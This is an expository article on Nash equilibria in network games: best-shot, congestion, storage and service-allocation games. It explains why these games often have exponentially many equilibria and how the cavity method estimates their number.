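# Multiple Nash Equilibria in Networked Resource-Allocation Games and the Limits of Equilibrium Prediction

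## Nash equilibrium and games over shared resources

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for every player such that no player gains by changing their own strategy alone. The mathematician John Nash defined it in a one-page article in 1950. It has since become the standard prediction, in economics and many other fields, of what people, firms or animals will do when each one's outcome depends on the others' choices. The prediction is most precise when a game has a single equilibrium. Many games have several, and games in which large numbers of players compete for or share resources over a network can have too many to list.

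### Games, strategies and equilibria

A game consists of a set of players and, for each player, a set of pure strategies and a payoff function that assigns a number to every combination of the players' strategies. The players choose simultaneously and independently. A player may also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over pure strategies. Players evaluate mixed strategies by expected payoff. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against the other players' strategies. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies.

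Suppose two users, A and B, must each send a job to either a fast server or a slow one without consulting each other. A user alone on the fast server gets a payoff of 3, and a user alone on the slow one gets 2. If both choose the fast server, they get 1 each, and if both choose the slow one, they get 0. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

| | B: fast | B: slow |
|---|---|---|
| **A: fast** | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
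| **A: slow** | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

If A is on the fast server and B is on the slow one, A's payoff would fall from 3 to 0 if A switched, and B's would fall from 2 to 1 if B switched, so neither wants to move. The reverse arrangement is an equilibrium for the same reason. Both equilibria are pure, because neither player randomises, and strict, because each player would do worse by deviating alone. *The Nash equilibrium* (Holt and Roth, 2004) describes an equilibrium as a set of strategies that no player would want to reconsider if all the players announced their strategies at once.

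The server game has a third equilibrium, in which each user picks the fast server with probability 3/4. Against an opponent who does this, the fast server yields 1 × 3/4 + 3 × 1/4 = 1.5 on average and the slow one yields 2 × 3/4 = 1.5, so a user is indifferent between them and randomising is a best response. This mixed equilibrium is not strict, because an indifferent user loses nothing by deviating. Van Damme (2002) points out in *Strategic equilibrium*, a survey of the field, that strict equilibria are always pure. The mixed equilibrium is also worse for both users than either pure one, because they both choose the same server with probability 5/8.

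Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, counting mixed ones. A pure equilibrium need not exist, and *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks with Constraints on Sharing* (2025) gives a small example in which the network rules it out. Three players, x, y and z, form a ring, and whoever buys a good shares it only with the next player. If nobody buys, everybody wants to. If x buys, y has no need to. Then z receives nothing from y and buys, so x receives the good from z and regrets the purchase. No set of purchases satisfies all three players, so the game has no pure equilibrium.

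### Players on a network

In a network game, each player's payoff depends on their own action and those of their neighbours on a graph. More distant players matter only indirectly, through chains of neighbours reacting to neighbours. Jackson and Zenou (2012), in *Games on Networks*, sort most of the network games that economists study into games of strategic complements, where more action by others makes a player want to act more, and games of strategic substitutes, where it makes a player want to act less.

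Davis, Goldman and colleagues (2011), in *Equilibria and Efficiency Loss in Games on Networks*, illustrate complements with an unlimited text-messaging plan, which becomes a better buy as more of one's friends sign up and start sending messages. Ordering a particular dish at a restaurant where the table shares the food is an example of substitutes, because one plate of it may be enough.

The standard network game of substitutes is the best-shot game, in which a player wants to pay for a good only if no neighbour provides it. Jackson and Zenou's illustration is a book that its owner readily lends. Access to the book is worth 1, and buying it costs c, which is between 0 and 1. A buyer gets 1 − c, a player who can borrow from a neighbour gets 1, and a player with no book nearby gets 0. In a pure equilibrium, two linked players never both buy, since either could save c by borrowing from the other.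 A player whose neighbours don't buy always does, since 1 − c is greater than 0. The buyers therefore form a maximal independent set, which is a set of nodes with no links between them that cannot be enlarged without including two linked nodes.

One network can contain several very different such sets. *Network Games* (Galeotti, Goyal and colleagues, 2006) describes two equilibria on a star, a network in which one central player is linked to all the others and they have no links to each other. Either the centre buys and everyone else borrows, or everyone else buys and the centre borrows. The centre, which has the most links, does worst of all the players in the first equilibrium and best in the second.

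In a resource-allocation game, players choose what to use or provide, and each choice changes the value of the resources to others. The best-shot game is one example. Bramoullé and Kranton (2007), in *Public goods in networks*, study goods that people share along social or geographic links, and prove that every social network has an equilibrium in which some people contribute and others free ride. In other resource-allocation games, players crowd each other, as when drivers choose roads and each additional car slows the rest. Congestion follows the logic of substitutes on each road separately, because a road becomes less attractive as more people use it. Altarelli, Braunstein and Dall'Asta (2014), in *Statics and dynamics of selfish interactions in distributed service systems*, consider people who choose among hospitals, download servers or wireless access points, where each user can reach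 only some of the service units and each unit has limited capacity.

### Rosenthal's congestion game

In 1973 the economist Robert Rosenthal found a class of crowding games that always have a pure equilibrium. Each game has a finite set of resources, such as the segments of a road network. Each player chooses a bundle of resources, such as a route, from a list that may differ from player to player. Let v_r(k) be the payoff that each user of resource r gets from it when k players use it, and let n_r be the number of players who actually use it. Delays and costs are represented by negative values of v_r(k). A player's total payoff is the sum of v_r(n_r) over the resources in their bundle.

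Rosenthal's argument rests on a single function of everybody's choices:

P = Σ_r [ v_r(1) + v_r(2) + … + v_r(n_r) ]

Let one player switch to a different bundle while the others stay put. For every resource r that the player leaves, the sum loses its last term, v_r(n_r), which is exactly what the player was getting from r. For every resource q that the player joins, the sum gains a new last term, v_q(n_q + 1), which is exactly what the player now gets from q. Resources in both bundles keep the same number of users and contribute no change. Hence

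change in P = Σ_joined v_q(n_q + 1) − Σ_left v_r(n_r) = change in the player's own payoff.

A game is a potential game if a single function, called the potential, changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff does whenever that player alone changes strategy. The derivation holds for v_r of any shape, provided that the payoff from a resource depends on how many players use it and not on who they are.

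The potential, P, is a different quantity from the players' total payoff. In the server game, P is 4 when both users pick the fast server (3 for the first user plus 1 for the second), but their payoffs total only 2. P is 5 in each of the two pure equilibria and 2 when both users pick the slow server.

Every finite potential game has a pure equilibrium, because a finite set of strategy combinations must include one at which the potential P is highest. No player can raise P from there by moving alone, so no player can raise their own payoff. Players can also reach an equilibrium without an overview of the game if they take turns and move only when doing so improves their own payoff. Each such move raises P, so they never return to an earlier combination. Since there are finitely many combinations, they must eventually stop at one where no player can improve their payoff alone.

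The same reasoning shows why a game can have several equilibria. An equilibrium only has to be a local maximum of P, meaning that no single player's move would raise P. Suppose that user A can reach servers 1 and 2 while user B can reach servers 1 and 3. Server 1 yields 5 to a lone user and 1 each to two users, server 2 yields 2, and server 3 yields 4. With A on server 1 and B on server 3, P is 9. With A on server 2 and B on server 1, P is 7. In the other two arrangements it is 6. The arrangement with P at 7 is a strict equilibrium, because A would drop from 2 to 1 by moving to server 1, and B would drop from 5 to 4 by moving to server 3. Getting from there to the arrangement with P at 9 requires both users to move, and equilibrium only rules out gains that one player can make alone. A large network can have very many such local maxima.

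An equilibrium can exist and still be hard to find. Computer scientists showed in 2004 that finding a pure equilibrium of a network congestion game is as hard as any problem in PLS, a large class of problems that ask for a local optimum. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan, 2026) proves that the problem remains hard when mixed equilibria are also accepted, even if the delay on each road is proportional to the number of drivers on it. This result is strong evidence that no efficient general method exists.

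A pure equilibrium is not always guaranteed when crowding on one resource can affect the cost of another, as when traffic on one road delays cars at a shared crossing. *Pure Nash Equilibria in Resource Graph Games* (Harks, Klimm and Matuschke, 2020) shows that one is certain to exist, whatever bundles the players may choose from, only if these cross-effects are linear and symmetric, meaning that road r affects road q as strongly as q affects r. The conditions are much stricter when players differ in weight, as a lorry and a small car do. The cost functions themselves must then be linear with symmetric cross-effects, or exponential with no cross-effects.

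### Reasons to expect equilibrium play

The existence of equilibria in these games does not mean that anyone will play them. Holt and Roth distinguish three interpretations of an equilibrium, each of which gives a reason to expect players to reach one.

The oldest argument for expecting equilibrium play relies on reasoning alone. Suppose there is a complete theory of what every rational player should do, and all the players know it. If the prescribed strategies were not an equilibrium, at least one player could do better by deviating, so the theory would be self-defeating. Van Damme traces this argument to Nash, who started from the principle that "a rational prediction should be unique" and that players should be able to know it without wanting to depart from it. The argument assumes a unique prediction, which matters a good deal for games with many equilibria.

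Learning is a less demanding way to reach equilibrium. Players who know little about the game may adjust their behaviour to what others did last time, and this adjustment can settle at an equilibrium. Nash also proposed this interpretation, which he called mass action. Biologists use a version that involves no reasoning, in which the probabilities in a mixed strategy represent the shares of a population that behave in each way, and fitter behaviour spreads. In a potential game, the turn-taking process described above is a simple model of learning that always ends in a pure equilibrium. More generally, Holt and Roth report that laboratory subjects converge quickly on equilibrium in some games, while in others equilibrium remains a poor predictor of behaviour.

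The remaining reason is agreement. If the players can talk beforehand and settle on an equilibrium, the agreement needs no outside enforcement, because each player does best by keeping to it as long as the others do. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* recounts the game theorist Robert Aumann's objection that this does not always hold. Suppose that each of two partners benefits when the other invests in a joint project, whether or not they invest themselves. Each then has a motive to promise to invest, whatever they actually plan to do, so the listener learns only what the speaker wants them to do. The objection is sound for games with that payoff structure, but the server game has a different one. A user bound for the fast server wants the other on the slow one, and a user bound for the slow server wants the other on the fast one, so each has a reason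 to announce their plans truthfully.

### Exponential growth and the entropy of equilibria

The number of pure equilibria in a best-shot game can grow exponentially with the number of players. In a network of separate triangles, each a group of three mutual neighbours, exactly one player per triangle buys the book in equilibrium, and it can be any of the three. The triangles do not affect each other, so each one multiplies the number of equilibria by three, and a network of N players has 3^(N/3). Ten triangles, with 30 players, have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 pure equilibria, and a hundred triangles, with 300 players, have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Dall'Asta, Pin and Ramezanpour (2009), in *Statistical Mechanics of maximal independent sets*, cite a 1965 theorem that no network of N players can have more.

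Numbers of this size are awkward to handle, and researchers usually take logarithms. The entropy of equilibria is the natural logarithm of the number of equilibria, often divided by the number of players. For the triangles it is (N/3) × ln 3, or about 110 when N is 300. Per player it is (ln 3)/3, or about 0.37, whatever the size of the network. The name comes from statistical physics, where entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with a given description of a material. A positive entropy per player in the limit of a large network means that the number of equilibria grows exponentially. If the entropy per player tends to zero, the number grows more slowly than that or not at all. (In work on games between two players with many strategies each, such as *Statistical mechanics of random two-player games*, the divisor is the size of the game and not the number of players.)

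Researchers can also compute the entropy separately for equilibria with a given property, such as a given total payoff. Small differences in entropy per player correspond to large differences in the number of equilibria. If one type of equilibrium has an entropy per player of 0.30 and another has 0.25, the first type outnumbers the second by a factor of e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, in a game with 1,000 players. Almost every equilibrium is then of the first type, but the definition of equilibrium does not imply that players are more likely to reach one of that type.

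The equilibrium condition still excludes almost every outcome in the triangles. The 300 players have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible combinations of buying and not buying, and fewer than one in 10⁴² of them is an equilibrium. That leaves more than 10⁴⁷ equilibria. An observer who knew that play was in equilibrium would know that exactly 100 people own the book, but not which 100. On a star, even the number of buyers is uncertain, since it may be one or everybody except the centre. Altarelli and colleagues write that when a game has multiple equilibria, all of them are equally rational, and there is no a priori way to say which one the players would choose. *Entropy and typical properties of Nash equilibria in two-player games* calls this a serious drawback, because a predictive theory ought to identify the equilibrium that players will choose.

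## How local choices multiply into exponentially many equilibria

The best-shot game is useful for studying the number of equilibria because its pure equilibria are the maximal independent sets of the network. Mathematicians have counted these sets since the 1960s, and physicists later developed ways to estimate their number in networks too large to search exhaustively.

### The pure equilibria of the best-shot game

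In the best-shot game, a player who buys the good gets 1 − c, where c is its price. A player who doesn't buy gets 1 if a neighbor has the good to lend and 0 otherwise. Dall'Asta, Pin and Ramezanpour (2018), in *Optimal equilibria of the best shot game*, give the example of towns that each decide whether to pay for a library or a fire brigade. Two towns are linked if they are close enough for one library to serve both.

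As shown earlier, the buyers in a pure equilibrium always form a maximal independent set. Conversely, if all the members of a maximal independent set buy and nobody else does, the result is an equilibrium. A member has no buying neighbour, so its payoff would drop from 1 − c to 0 if it stopped buying. A non-member must have a neighbour in the set, because otherwise it could be added to the set, so buying would lower its payoff from 1 to 1 − c. Anyone who deviates is worse off, so all these equilibria are strict. They are also the same for every c between 0 and 1.

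An equilibrium is also easy to construct by going through the players in any order and having each one buy unless a neighbour has already bought. This procedure can produce every equilibrium, because an order that starts with an equilibrium's buyers leads to that equilibrium.

Much of this carries over when players choose how much to contribute. In Bramoullé and Kranton's model, a player benefits from the sum of their own effort and their neighbours' efforts. Pandit and Kulkarni (2016), in *Refinement of the Equilibrium of Public Goods Games over Networks*, describe its "specialised" equilibria, in which some players make the full effort they would make alone and the others make none. These equilibria correspond one to one to the maximal independent sets. The model also has other equilibria. For example, two players linked only to each other can split the full effort in any proportion, which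 gives infinitely many equilibria. Ghosh and Kundu (2019), in *Best-shot network games with continuous action space*, show that every equilibrium is specialised if the benefit depends on the largest contribution nearby instead of the sum. With other kinds of benefit, a pure equilibrium may not exist. *Computing Equilibria in Binary Networked Public Goods Games* proves that when players differ in their costs and benefits, deciding whether a buy-or-not game has any pure equilibrium is NP-complete, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

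### The largest possible number

Moon and Moser (1965) proved in *On Cliques in Graphs* that no network of N players has more than 3^(N/3) pure equilibria, the number reached when the players form separate triangles. (If N is not a multiple of three, the exact maximum is slightly lower, at 4 × 3^((N−4)/3) when one player is left over and 2 × 3^((N−2)/3) when two are.) Their proof is about cliques, which are groups of nodes that are all linked to each other and that no further node can join. Swapping links and non-links turns cliques into maximal independent sets, so the same bound applies to both.

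Their proof reshapes an arbitrary network without reducing the number of equilibria. Suppose x and y are neighbours, and y buys in at least as many equilibria as x does. They rewire x so that it keeps its link to y but otherwise has exactly the same neighbours as y. This may remove the equilibria in which x bought, but it preserves all those in which x did not. Each equilibrium in which y buys now has a counterpart in which x buys instead. There are at least as many of these counterparts as lost equilibria, so the total cannot fall.

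Repeating this in a suitable order leads to a network in which any two neighbours have all their other neighbours in common. Such a network consists of separate groups in which everyone is linked to everyone else. One player buys in each group, so the number of equilibria is the product of the group sizes. Splitting a group of five into two and three raises the product, because 2 × 3 is 6, and splitting larger groups raises it even more. A group of four gives the same product as two pairs, and two groups of three (9) give a larger product than three pairs (8). The product is therefore largest when as many groups as possible have three members. Dall'Asta and colleagues' *Statistical Mechanics of maximal independent sets* cites a 1993 theorem that the maximum in networks without triangles is 2^(N/2), which separate pairs reach.

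A large network can have few equilibria. If all N players are neighbours of each other, one buys and the rest borrow, so there are only N equilibria. A star has two equilibria, whatever its size. In both networks, one purchase determines what everyone else does. The entropy of equilibria per player is (ln N)/N in the fully connected network and (ln 2)/N in the star, and both tend to zero as the network grows.

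### Networks in one piece

A connected network can have nearly as many equilibria as one made of separate groups. Furedi (1987), in *The Number of Maximal Independent Sets in Connected Graphs*, found the maximum number for connected networks of more than 50 players. When N = 3t, the network with the most equilibria consists of t triangles, with one chosen player linked to one member of each of the other triangles. If the chosen player buys, each of the other t − 1 triangles has two possible buyers left, which gives 2^(t−1) equilibria. If the chosen player does not buy, there are two possible buyers in that player's own triangle and three in each of the others, which gives another 2 × 3^(t−1). With 300 players, the total is about two-thirds of the number for separate triangles, and the entropy per player hardly changes.

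Furedi's network has a hub with links to every triangle. On a ring, by contrast, every player has just two neighbours. Two buyers cannot stand next to each other, and three non-buyers in a row cannot occur either, because the middle one would want to buy. Going round the ring, the next buyer is thus always two or three places further on, and an equilibrium is a way of dividing the ring into steps of two and three. In a straight row of N places, the last step is either a two or a three, so the number of ways to fill the row is the number for N − 2 places plus the number for N − 3. Closing the row into a ring changes the starting values but not the rule:

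P(N) = P(N−2) + P(N−3)

Rings of three, four and five players have 3, 2 and 5 equilibria, and the rule then gives 5, 7, 10, 12, 17 and so on, which are the Perrin numbers. To find how fast they grow, suppose that P(N) is proportional to x^N. The rule then becomes x³ = x + 1, and the only real solution is about 1.3247. A ring of 30 players has 4,610 equilibria and a ring of 300 has about 4 × 10³⁶. The entropy per player is ln 1.3247, or 0.281, compared with 0.366 for separate triangles.

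As in the ring, the number of equilibria grows exponentially in any network where every player has at least one link and at most D, with D fixed as N grows. We can pick pairs of neighbours one at a time, each with no links to the pairs already picked, until no such pair is left. Each pair rules out at most 2D² links, and the network has at least N/2 links, so there are at least N/(4D²) pairs. In each pair, either player can be the buyer. These purchases do not conflict, and the construction described earlier extends them to a full equilibrium. Different choices of buyers lead to different equilibria, so the network has at least 2^(N/(4D²)) of them. For D = 3 this bound is only about 1.02^N, far below the real number, but it is still exponential. The bound does not grow exponentially for a star, because the centre gains a link with every new player and D therefore grows with N.

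Dall'Asta and colleagues prove a related result about how the equilibria differ. If one borrower starts to buy when play is in equilibrium, the neighbours who were buying stop, and some of their other neighbours may have to start, but the adjustment spreads no further. A sequence of such local changes can turn any equilibrium into any other. If everyone has few links, a large network has room for many of these changes in different places at once.

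### Averages over random networks

Irregular networks have no simple rule like the one for rings, but for a small network, one can check every combination of purchases. Dall'Asta and colleagues report in *Optimal equilibria of the best shot game* that one random network of 20 players, each with four links, has 128 equilibria among its roughly one million combinations. Two of these equilibria have four buyers, 25 have five, 58 have six, 42 have seven, and one has eight. Every ten additional players multiply the number of combinations to check by about a thousand.

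A way to avoid the search is to calculate the average number of equilibria over all networks of a certain kind, known as the first moment. Suppose that each pair of players has a link with probability p, independently of the other pairs. The average number of equilibria with M buyers is

C(N, M) × (1 − p)^(M(M−1)/2) × [1 − (1 − p)^M]^(N−M)

The first factor is the number of ways to choose M buyers out of N players. The second is the probability that no two of them are neighbours. The third is the probability that each of the other N − M players has at least one buyer as a neighbour. If the average number of links per player is z, and ρ = M/N is the share of players who buy, the logarithm of the average divided by N approaches

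s₁(ρ) = −ρ ln ρ − (1−ρ) ln(1−ρ) − zρ²/2 + (1−ρ) ln(1 − e^(−zρ))

For z = 3, this curve peaks at about 0.22, near a share of 0.43, and it is negative for shares below 0.253 or above 0.631. Where it is negative, the average number of equilibria shrinks exponentially as the network grows. The probability that a network has at least one such equilibrium cannot exceed the average number, so this part of the argument rigorously shows that almost no large network has equilibria with those shares.

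A positive value of s₁ is weaker evidence, because a few exceptional networks can dominate an average. For example, *Statistical physics approach to graphical games* (Ramezanpour, Realpe-Gomez and Zecchina, 2018) studies a game with two actions per player in which all payoffs are independent random numbers. Each of the 2^N combinations is an equilibrium with probability 2^(−N), so the average number of pure equilibria is exactly 1, whatever the size of the network. Yet when each player has a fixed number of neighbours, almost every large network has none. Any two neighbours have a small chance of having payoffs that never let both be satisfied, whatever the players around them do, and a large network has so many separate pairs that at least one pair almost certainly has such payoffs.

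Ramezanpour and colleagues also adjusted the random payoffs so that one arbitrary combination of choices would be an equilibrium, and calculated that the game then had exponentially many equilibria. Any two neighbours have a fixed chance of reaching another equilibrium by switching together, and the number of pairs that can do so independently grows with the network. The equilibria multiply for the same reason as in the triangles, although the payoffs were not designed to produce the additional equilibria.

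To show that the typical number of equilibria is close to the average, one would normally also calculate the average of the squared number. Dall'Asta and colleagues tried this for the best-shot game on random networks, but it gave only the trivial lower bound of zero on the probability that an equilibrium exists.

### The cavity method

Dall'Asta and colleagues estimate the typical number with the cavity method, which physicists developed for disordered materials. In computer science, the version they use goes by the name of belief propagation. The idea is to remove a player j, leaving a "cavity", and to look at the branch of the network that hangs from one of j's neighbours, i. Consider all the ways of arranging purchases in the branch that leave everyone in it satisfied, except perhaps i, who may still need j to buy. They fall into three groups, with these proportions:

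- r₁: i buys.
- r₀: i does not buy, but at least one of i's other neighbours does.
- r₀₀: neither i nor any of i's other neighbours buys, so i depends on j.

The proportions for i follow from those of i's other neighbours, k, each at the head of a smaller branch:

r₁ ∝ Π (1 − r₁ᵏ)

r₀ ∝ Π (1 − r₀₀ᵏ) − Π r₀ᵏ

r₀₀ ∝ Π r₀ᵏ

Here Π is a product over the neighbours k, the superscript k marks a proportion as neighbour k's, and ∝ means that one rescales the three results to add up to 1. In the first line, i buys, so none of the neighbours may buy. In the last line, neither i nor any neighbour buys, so each neighbour must already have a supplier further out. The second line is the total for all cases in which i does not buy and no neighbour depends on i, minus those in which no neighbour buys.

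On a tree, which is a network without loops, starting at the ends and working inwards gives exact results. A large random network with few links per player has loops, but most are long, so the surroundings of a typical player look like a tree. On such a network, one starts with arbitrary proportions and applies the equations repeatedly until the proportions stop changing.

If every player has the same number of links, K, the same three proportions can hold everywhere, and each product becomes a power of K − 1. The entropy per player is then

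s = ln[(1−r₁)^K + (1−r₀₀)^K − r₀^K] − (K/2) ln[r₀² + 2r₁(r₀ + r₀₀)]

The first term measures how many arrangements are possible around each player. It counts every link twice, once from each end, and the second term corrects for this. The share of players who buy is (1−r₁)^K divided by the first square bracket.

The case K = 2 can be solved by hand. Each player then has only one neighbour other than j, and the equations reduce to

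r₁ = (1 − r₁)/Z, r₀ = r₁/Z, r₀₀ = r₀/Z

where Z is the number that makes the proportions add up to 1. It follows that 1 − r₁, which equals r₀ + r₀₀, is r₁/Z + r₁/Z². Putting this into the first equation gives Z = 1/Z + 1/Z², or Z³ = Z + 1. That is the equation for the ring, with the same solution, 1.3247. The proportions are r₁ = 0.430, r₀ = 0.325 and r₀₀ = 0.245. The entropy formula gives 0.281, as it should, and the share of buyers is 0.411. The method recovers the right growth rate even though a ring is a loop, because a long ring looks like an endless line from any point on it.

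For K = 3, a numerical solution gives r₁ = 0.372, r₀ = 0.443 and r₀₀ = 0.185. The entropy is 0.262 per player and the share of buyers is 0.352. The number of equilibria therefore grows as about 1.30^N, so a random network of 300 players with three links each has around 10³⁴ equilibria.

These figures describe the most numerous equilibria. To count those with a different share of buyers, Dall'Asta and colleagues multiply the weight of each arrangement by e^(−μ) for every buyer in it. Raising μ gives more weight to equilibria with fewer buyers, so varying it traces out the entropy as a function of the share. With three links per player, the entropy falls to zero at shares of 0.264 and 0.458. In a network of 1,000 players, an equilibrium can therefore have between about 264 and 458 buyers, although the vast majority have close to 352.

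The entropies and most common shares in the table below are solutions of the equations above. The ranges for three or more links come from Dall'Asta and colleagues, and the range for two links follows from the steps of two and three on a ring.

| Links per player | Entropy per player | Most common share of buyers | Range of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.281 | 0.411 | 0.333–0.500 |
| 3 | 0.262 | 0.352 | 0.264–0.458 |
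| 4 | 0.248 | 0.311 | 0.223–0.419 |
| 5 | 0.236 | 0.281 | 0.196–0.387 |

For a network of 20 players, the entropy of 0.248 per player in the row for four links would mean about 140 equilibria with an average of 6.2 buyers. The 20-player network above has 128 equilibria with an average of 6.1 buyers. The close match is partly luck, since other networks of the same size and type have very different distributions.

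### How far to trust the estimates

The cavity equations are exact only on trees. On random networks, they rely on the assumption that the branches around a player affect each other only through that player, which corresponds to a condition physicists call replica symmetry. This condition can fail when the equilibria split into clusters that are far apart, so that choices in distant parts of the network depend on each other.

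For three links per player, the equations stop converging when the share of buyers exceeds 0.425. The upper limit of 0.458 therefore comes from a region where the assumption is known to fail. Dall'Asta and colleagues repeated the calculation there with a more elaborate version of the method that allows for clusters, but they note that its solutions may be unstable too. They also found signs of clustering in a narrow interval near the lower limit, but this should not affect the total number of equilibria. The first-moment bound is not a reliable check in these networks, because their formula for it is approximate. At a share of 0.352, it gives an entropy of 0.257, slightly less than the cavity value it is supposed to bound from above.

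The middle of the range is better supported. Dall'Asta and colleagues also estimated the entropy by simulation in networks of 1,000 players with either exactly four links each or four on average. They started from random choices, gradually increased the penalty for choices that were not best responses, and calculated the entropy from the rate at which those penalized choices disappeared. The results agreed with the cavity method wherever its equations converge. For three links per player, a search algorithm based on the same equations found equilibria with shares as low as 0.267 and as high as 0.449 in networks of 10,000 players. These equilibria can be checked directly, so they do not depend on the method's assumptions. Only the outermost parts of the range remain uncertain, and searching is unlikely to resolve them because finding the equilibrium with the fewest or the most buyers is NP-hard.

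### Storage networks

Equilibria multiply in a similar way when computers store data for each other. *Optimal Versus Nash Equilibrium Computation for Networked Resource Allocation* (Etesami, 2014) analyses a game in which each server has room for one of k files but needs all of them. It fetches each missing file from the nearest server that has it, at a cost that depends on the distance. A server that replaces file A with file B must fetch A from the nearest other copy but no longer has to fetch B. An allocation is therefore an equilibrium if every server stores the file whose nearest other copy is farthest away.

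Suppose there are two files and the servers come in close pairs, with long distances between pairs. If both servers in a pair stored the same file, either would do better by switching, because the other file would be far away and its current file would still be next door. In equilibrium, each pair therefore holds both files, which it can do in two ways, so N servers have 2^(N/2) equilibria, or about 10⁴⁵ for 300 servers. With three files and close groups of three, each group can arrange the files in six ways, giving 6^(N/3) equilibria.

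Etesami also shows that this game can be translated into the well-known Max-k-Cut problem. The goal in that problem is to divide the nodes of a network with weighted links into k groups so that the links between different groups have the largest possible total weight. A division is flip-optimal if moving any single node to another group would not increase that total. In the translation, the servers are the nodes, and the links between them have weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, from the most distant pair to the closest. If no two distances are equal, an allocation is an equilibrium exactly when grouping the servers by the file they store is flip-optimal.

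When a server switches from A to B, the total gains its links to the other holders of A and loses its links to the holders of B. Each power of two is greater than the sum of all the smaller ones, so whether the total rises depends only on the heaviest of these links, which is the one to the nearest of these servers. If that server holds A, the total rises. The nearest other copy of A is then closer than the nearest copy of B, so the switch also saves the server money. The proof therefore depends only on the ranking of the distances, not their size.

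Etesami remarks that the result extends to equal distances if the weights are powers of N instead of powers of two. Only half of it does. Every flip-optimal division is still an equilibrium, but an equilibrium need not be flip-optimal. Suppose four servers are at equal distances from each other, and three store one file while the fourth stores the other. No server can gain by switching, but moving one of the three would raise the number of links between the groups from three to four.

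The total weight between groups acts like the potential in Rosenthal's congestion game. It rises whenever a server lowers its own cost, though not by the amount the cost falls, so servers that improve one at a time again reach an equilibrium. This depends on every server needing all the files equally often. If their needs differ, a game with as few as three files may have no pure equilibrium. The model also lets a server answer any number of requests, whereas limits on how many users a provider can serve are another source of equilibria.

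## The full range of equilibria in one service-allocation game

Players in the best-shot game choose only whether to buy, while users in the service-provision game choose among many units. The users' total utility can be twelve times as high in the best equilibrium as in the worst. Altarelli and colleagues estimated how many equilibria the service-provision game has at each level of total utility, then simulated which of them selfish users reach.

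### The model

Each user needs service from one of the units, such as hospitals, that they can reach. If user u can reach unit a, then w_ua is the load that u would place on a, and v_ua is the value that u would get from it. The combined load of a unit's users cannot exceed its capacity. Users can switch to any unit in reach that still has room for them. A user who finds no room goes without service and gets a value of 0. An allocation is a pure equilibrium if no user can get more value by switching.

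Unlike in Rosenthal's congestion game, other users don't affect the value of a unit until it is too full to admit anyone else. A move can open or close options for other people, but it leaves their current payoffs unchanged. The sum of all payoffs, or total utility, therefore changes by exactly the mover's gain, so total utility is a potential. The allocation with the highest total utility is then a pure equilibrium, so one always exists. However, *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* (2026) gives an example of a game with hard capacity limits that has no equilibrium.

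### Three users and two units

Altarelli and colleagues illustrate the game with three users who must each use either unit a, which has a capacity of 3, or unit b, which has a capacity of 4.

| User | Load on a | Value of a | Load on b | Value of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Only four of the eight possible allocations respect both capacities, and two of them are equilibria.

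| On a | On b | Load on a | Load on b | Total utility | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | yes |
| 2, 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | no |
| 1 | 2, 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | yes |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | no |

(The article gives the total utility of the worse equilibrium as 2, but the payoffs of 2, 0 and 1 add up to 3.)

In the worse equilibrium, user 2 gets nothing from b and would get 3 from a, but user 1 fills a. User 1 prefers a to b, and could not move to b anyway because b is also full. Users 1 and 2 could reach the better equilibrium only by swapping places at the same time, which would leave user 1 worse off.

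Any move by a single user into or out of the worse equilibrium would break a capacity limit, so users who adjust one at a time end up there only if they start there. For example, from the allocation with a total utility of 1, user 2 moves from b to a and gains 3. This makes room for user 3 to move to b and gain 1, which brings the total to 5.

The order of arrival can also produce the worse equilibrium. If users arrive one by one and each takes the best unit that still has room, the result depends on whether user 1 arrives before user 2. Three of the six possible orders lead to the worse equilibrium.

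### A thousand users

For their main results, Altarelli and colleagues generated random games with 1,000 users and 100 units, each with a capacity of 120. Each user can reach each unit with probability 0.2, so a user has access to about 20 units. Loads are whole numbers from 6 to 15, and values are whole numbers from 1 to 10.

The correlation between load and value, c, determines how harshly users compete. When c is −1, a load of 6 always comes with a value of 10, a load of 7 with a value of 9, and so on, so users prefer the units where their load is smallest. When c is +1, they prefer the units where their load is largest. When c is 0, load and value are unrelated.

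This kind of game has many equilibria only if capacity is neither abundant nor very scarce. Users would all choose their favourite units if each user's favourite unit had room, and if no unit had room for even the smallest load, the only equilibrium would leave everyone unserved. The total capacity of 12,000 lies between these extremes, since the 1,000 users would need 6,000 at the smallest load and 15,000 at the largest.

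For one game with c = −1, the cavity method gives a natural logarithm of about 2,598 for the number of equilibria, or roughly 10¹¹²⁸ equilibria. This is as many outcomes as there would be if each user chose freely among 13 units. Each user can reach only about 20 units, so the equilibrium condition narrows individual behaviour very little.

The average total utility over all these equilibria is about 4,182. The best equilibrium reaches 9,868, which is also the total if every user had their favourite unit. In the worst equilibrium that Altarelli and colleagues found, total utility is 800, because 800 users each get a value of 1 and impose a load of 15, while the other 200 get no service. Every unit is full in this equilibrium, so a provider who looked only at capacity use would not notice the problem.

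### The gap between good and bad equilibria

According to the cavity calculation, this game has no equilibria with a total utility between about 4,464 and 9,863. The upper edge is approximate, since simulations found a few equilibria as low as 9,857. The gap exists because load and value always add up to 16 when c is −1. If everyone has service, total utility and total load therefore add up to 16,000, so total utility falls as total load rises.

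In an equilibrium where many users get poor service, every unit has at most 5 of its capacity free. If a unit had 6 or more free, one of those users could move there with a load of 6 and get a value of 10. The total load across the 100 units is therefore at least 11,500, so total utility is at most 4,500. It is lower still if some users have no service.

In a good equilibrium, nearly every user imposes a load of 6, and the total load is only about half the capacity. A few units may still be full, but a user who cannot get into a favourite unit will almost always find another worth 9. Total utility is then at most about 1,000 below the optimum, or around 9,000 or more. This rough argument rules out equilibria with total utility between about 4,500 and 9,000, and the cavity calculation widens the gap.

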